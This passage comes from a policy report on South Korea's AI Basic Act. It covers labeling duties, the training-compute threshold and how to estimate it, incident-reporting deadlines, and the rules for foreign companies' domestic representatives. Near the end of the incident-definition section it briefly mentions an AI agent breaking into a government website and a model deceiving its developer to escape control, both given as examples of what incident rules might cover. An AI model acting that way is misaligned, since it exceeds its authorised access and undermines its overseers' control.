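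The studio is a user, like the film producer in MSIT's example, so it does not have to keep the label. If it crops out the logo, the Act gives MSIT no basis for penalizing it, as Shin & Kim points out. The coffee company and the website also have no labeling duty under the Act, as long as they only publish the picture. Korean consumers may therefore see an unlabeled advertisement even though the only company with a labeling duty has complied.

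If the studio instead builds the generator into an online tool that clients use to make their own advertisements, it is offering an AI service and becomes an operator. It must then inform those clients and label what they download. Whether the law applies is less certain if the studio is also abroad, because the generator then has no Korean user and its only link to Korea is an advertisement that someone else chose to run there.

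### The duty since January 2026

How well companies comply with the labeling duty is not established, and enforcement is a poor guide during the grace period. Digital Today reported that industry was anxious about the duty when the Act took effect. 정 (2026), writing for the Startup Alliance in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, found that companies broadly supported the aim of countering deepfakes and disinformation but were unsure what counts as AI-generated when AI only edits or converts existing material, whether labels survive distribution, and who is responsible. 정 warned that the duty could become a formality that burdens companies without protecting users much.

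Besides the labeling bills from the summer of 2026, a proposal already before the Assembly in February addresses the gap in the advertisement example. According to the Korean version of Shin & Kim's note, it would amend the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection to require people who post AI-generated content to label it. The coffee company would then probably have to label its advertisement even if the studio had removed the generator's logo. The proposal resembles BSA's idea of making publishers responsible, except that generators would keep their own duty.

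## The compute threshold and the domestic representative

The high-impact and labeling rules depend on what an AI system is for or what it produces. Article 32, on safety, and Article 36, on domestic representatives, depend mainly on size. The two articles are linked because a foreign company's representative files its Article 32 reports. ITI's requests on both articles are unknown.

### Which systems the safety duties cover

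A system must meet all three of the decree's conditions, as ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026. Its training must have used a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. According to Cooley, the 10²⁶ figure was already in the draft that MSIT published for formal comment. Any request made after November 2025 to change it therefore failed.

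The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. The operator must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of both to the minister.

Only the first condition is numerical, and a developer can check its compute total in its own records. What counts as "most advanced" changes with each new generation of models. A developer could also argue that its system does not meet the third condition because its safeguards make serious harm unlikely.

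### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

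Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, above the Korean threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, roughly a third of the threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk. The smaller model would therefore face extra safety duties in Europe but not in Korea.

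For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters at a time, N would be 10¹¹ and the total about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The estimate also leaves out the compute used after the main training run. Developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of examples, and many use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers takes compute too. A developer close to the threshold would have to add up the compute shown in its actual records.

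Ordinary fine-tuning adds little compute relative to the threshold. Training the trillion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model would need about 27 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, nearly twice as many as it was originally trained on.

### Compute as a measure of risk

ITIF argued that compute does not reliably predict risk and that the government should test deployed models instead. It called for deleting the compute threshold in a 2025 press release, *Regulations Risk AI Framework Act's Strengths and Global Best Practice Potential*. The decree kept the threshold, so this request counts as rejected, though MSIT could not have granted it in full because the Act itself ties the safety duty to compute.

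Training compute is an unreliable measure of a model's abilities and risks. As training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with much less compute. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on many of the large model's abilities with little compute. Some models give better answers when they spend more compute on each question, and the training total does not include that compute. A small model trained on biological data might also be more dangerous than a large one used mostly to write marketing copy.

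The case for a threshold is that a regulator cannot test every model and needs some way to choose which ones to examine. A developer can predict its training compute before training starts, whereas tests of deployed models come too late to prevent harm during development. The ministry can also check the compute figure without agreeing with the developer about what is dangerous. The threshold spares universities and start-ups, which can rarely afford such large training runs.

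The decree already uses compute as a first filter, since a system above 10²⁶ FLOPs must also meet the other two conditions before the duties apply. Those conditions can exempt large models that pose little risk, but dangerous models below the threshold escape the duties even if they do badly in a test. MSIT could lower the threshold, but that would also bring in more harmless models. ITIF's tests would be more useful as an addition to the threshold, because the ministry could then cover a smaller model that proved dangerous. ZDNet Korea points out that the EU also considers a model's abilities and reach.

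### The draft notice on safety duties

In July 2026, MSIT sought comments on a draft notice that would prescribe how to count compute and report incidents. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected on 24 August. It asked for a delay and said the draft would prejudge questions it expected MSIT's study group to consider, including whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

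The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but an operator may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to the AI's performance. BSA wanted a definition of "materially contribute", which is hard to apply in some cases. If a training run fails and the developer restarts from a saved copy, the lost work probably need not count. It is less clear whether small trial runs count if they helped the developer choose settings for the final run.

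A company whose substantial changes to an AI system bring it under Article 32 would take on all the duties. BSA objected that companies fine-tune models routinely and that the draft does not define a substantial change. It also said that the modifying company would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data or the developer's test results.

The arithmetic above suggests that ordinary fine-tuning will almost never push a model over the compute threshold. A change is more likely to matter when the model is already above the threshold but does not yet meet the risk condition, for example if a company removes the model's safeguards or connects it to the controls of a power grid. BSA's point about missing information is strong in such cases.

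BSA proposed that a company that modifies a model be responsible only for risks arising from its own changes, and that the original developer not automatically be responsible for those risks. This is fair when the original model's risks are separate from those the changes create. But if a company removes safeguards that blocked a dangerous ability in the original model, the risk comes from both, and each company could blame the other.

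BSA also asked MSIT to apply Article 32 to models rather than systems, the reverse of its request on high-impact AI. The two requests are consistent because training compute is a property of the model, while a use such as hiring depends on the system.

#### Reporting incidents

An operator would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have to describe its emergency measures within seven days of that first report and explain the outcome within 15 days of it. The last report would cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat. BSA contrasted these deadlines with those in the EU and California. ZDNet Korea gives the deadline in New York's law, which takes effect in 2027.

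| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| South Korea, draft notice | 24 hours, with further reports 7 and 15 days after the first |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a possible death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
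| New York | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines are an imperfect comparison because they apply to high-risk systems, while Article 32 covers the largest models. Still, the Korean draft is stricter than the others except in California's emergency cases. BSA asked for more time for the first report and no fixed deadline for the last. The first request is weaker because the first report can be just a notice that an incident has happened. Finding the cause of an AI failure may well take more than 15 days, but MSIT could keep the deadline and allow extensions.

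BSA's objection to the definition of an incident is more important. The draft definition covers serious harm to public safety, as well as cases where a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights materializes because an AI system fails. Korea's constitution protects many basic rights, including equality, privacy and property, so BSA feared that companies might have to report minor errors such as an inaccurate output. It warned that companies could respond by looking for fewer risks. It wanted to limit reports to specific severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

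That list could leave out events a regulator would want to know about. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and the government later found that the company had not disclosed enough. A similar break-in would fall outside BSA's definition if it hurt no one and damaged nothing. Unlike BSA's definition, California's includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is hurt.

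BSA also wanted the 24-hour period to start only when the company confirms an incident, which would favor companies that investigate slowly. Its request to let companies use their existing cybersecurity procedures for follow-up work would be easier to grant.

The notice was still a draft at the end of October 2026, and its status since then is unclear. Without it, companies can rely only on the guideline.

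### When a foreign company needs a representative

Article 36 applies to AI business operators with no address or place of business in Korea. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists the four triggers in Article 29 of the final decree, any one of which is enough:

- revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year
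- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for ignoring an MSIT order to suspend or correct something

The International Trade Administration converts the two revenue figures to about US$662 million and US$6.6 million. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the figures for total revenue and users resemble those in Korea's privacy law, and the September 2025 draft already had the same three numerical triggers. Any request to raise one of those three numbers would therefore count as rejected.

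The decree counts only users in Korea but, as 이 describes it, does not limit revenue to Korea. Worldwide revenue is the more natural reading, though it is not established whether MSIT reads the decree this way. Min thought the thresholds were high enough to exempt all but the largest global firms. That is plausible for total revenue and users, but the difference between Korean and worldwide revenue matters most for the AI services threshold of US$6.6 million a year, which a fairly small software company can reach, especially if sales outside Korea count.

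Suppose a foreign company with no Korean office sells an AI writing tool to users in Korea and elsewhere. Last year its total revenue was 400 billion won, including 12 billion won from AI services. Its total revenue is well below the first trigger, but its AI revenue is above the second, so it must appoint a representative even if it has few Korean users. If only Korean revenue counted, and 3 billion won of its AI revenue came from Korea, it would not need one unless it met the user trigger or had an earlier fine.

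Exchange rates can also change the answer, because companies convert revenue at the previous year's average rate. If the company earns its AI revenue in dollars and the dollar falls by more than a sixth against the won, the same sales will come to less than 10 billion won.

### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks under the Act. It submits the results of the safety measures under Article 32, and it asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact. It also supports the company's measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The labeling duty is not one of its tasks. The representative of the company with the writing tool might have nothing to file, since the company has not trained a very large model and its tool is probably not high-impact.

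The representative can be a person or a firm with an address or place of business in Korea. It does not have to be Korean but should be able to deal with users and regulators in Korean. The company must report the representative's name and contact details to MSIT and publish them on its website.

Cooley describes the representative as legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the Act treats the violation as the foreign company's own. A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, whether it is the first violation or the third.

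The triggers for appointing a domestic representative are mostly based on the previous year, so a new laboratory could train a model large enough for Article 32 before it had much revenue or many Korean users. It would have to submit the safety reports to MSIT but would not yet need a representative to file them.

### The burden on foreign companies

The August 2025 letter from American trade associations, which CCIA published, listed the Act among Korea's trade barriers. It called the Act "EU-inspired" and said the law would put significant restrictions and obligations on American AI models and services. The letter objected to the whole law, but the representative duty is the part that applies only to foreign companies.

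The usual reply to the charge of discrimination, and a fair one, is that Korean companies already have an address where MSIT can reach them. Without a representative, the ministry may have no one in Korea to ask for a foreign company's documents or hold to a deadline. The EU also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint representatives, as the lawyer 이 notes. But while a representative makes a foreign company easier to reach, it does not make the company much easier to punish, because MSIT still has no power over its assets abroad.

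By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its report to MSIT, according to 이 at ZDNet Korea. Google had applied and was supplying further information, and OpenAI had not finished reporting. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to find out what was delaying them.

People in the industry gave two explanations: the large companies were already talking to MSIT about the Act, so appointing a representative did not seem urgent, and some may have been waiting to see whether the rules would change. The first explanation suggests that the duty adds little for the best-known companies, though it may be more useful for smaller ones that MSIT does not know.

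Companies with a Korean subsidiary might argue that they already have a place of business in Korea. An MSIT official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs it. This makes sense if the purpose is to reach the people in charge, but it fits less easily with a provision about companies that have no place of business in Korea.

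In May 2026, Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other members introduced a bill that would give priority to a company's Korean subsidiary as its representative. It would also require companies to name a contact person and report any change of representative. Korea's privacy law has had a similar rule on subsidiaries since October 2025. Before that rule took effect, the privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another company instead. A subsidiary is more likely to know how the service works and to have the attention of headquarters.

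In November 2026 the Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition regulator, also told large foreign platforms to appoint representatives under the e-commerce law by 21 January 2027. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, names OpenAI among the companies affected. OpenAI therefore faces separate representative rules for AI, privacy and e-commerce. A single appointment valid under all three laws would save such companies some work and give Korean users one address to write to.
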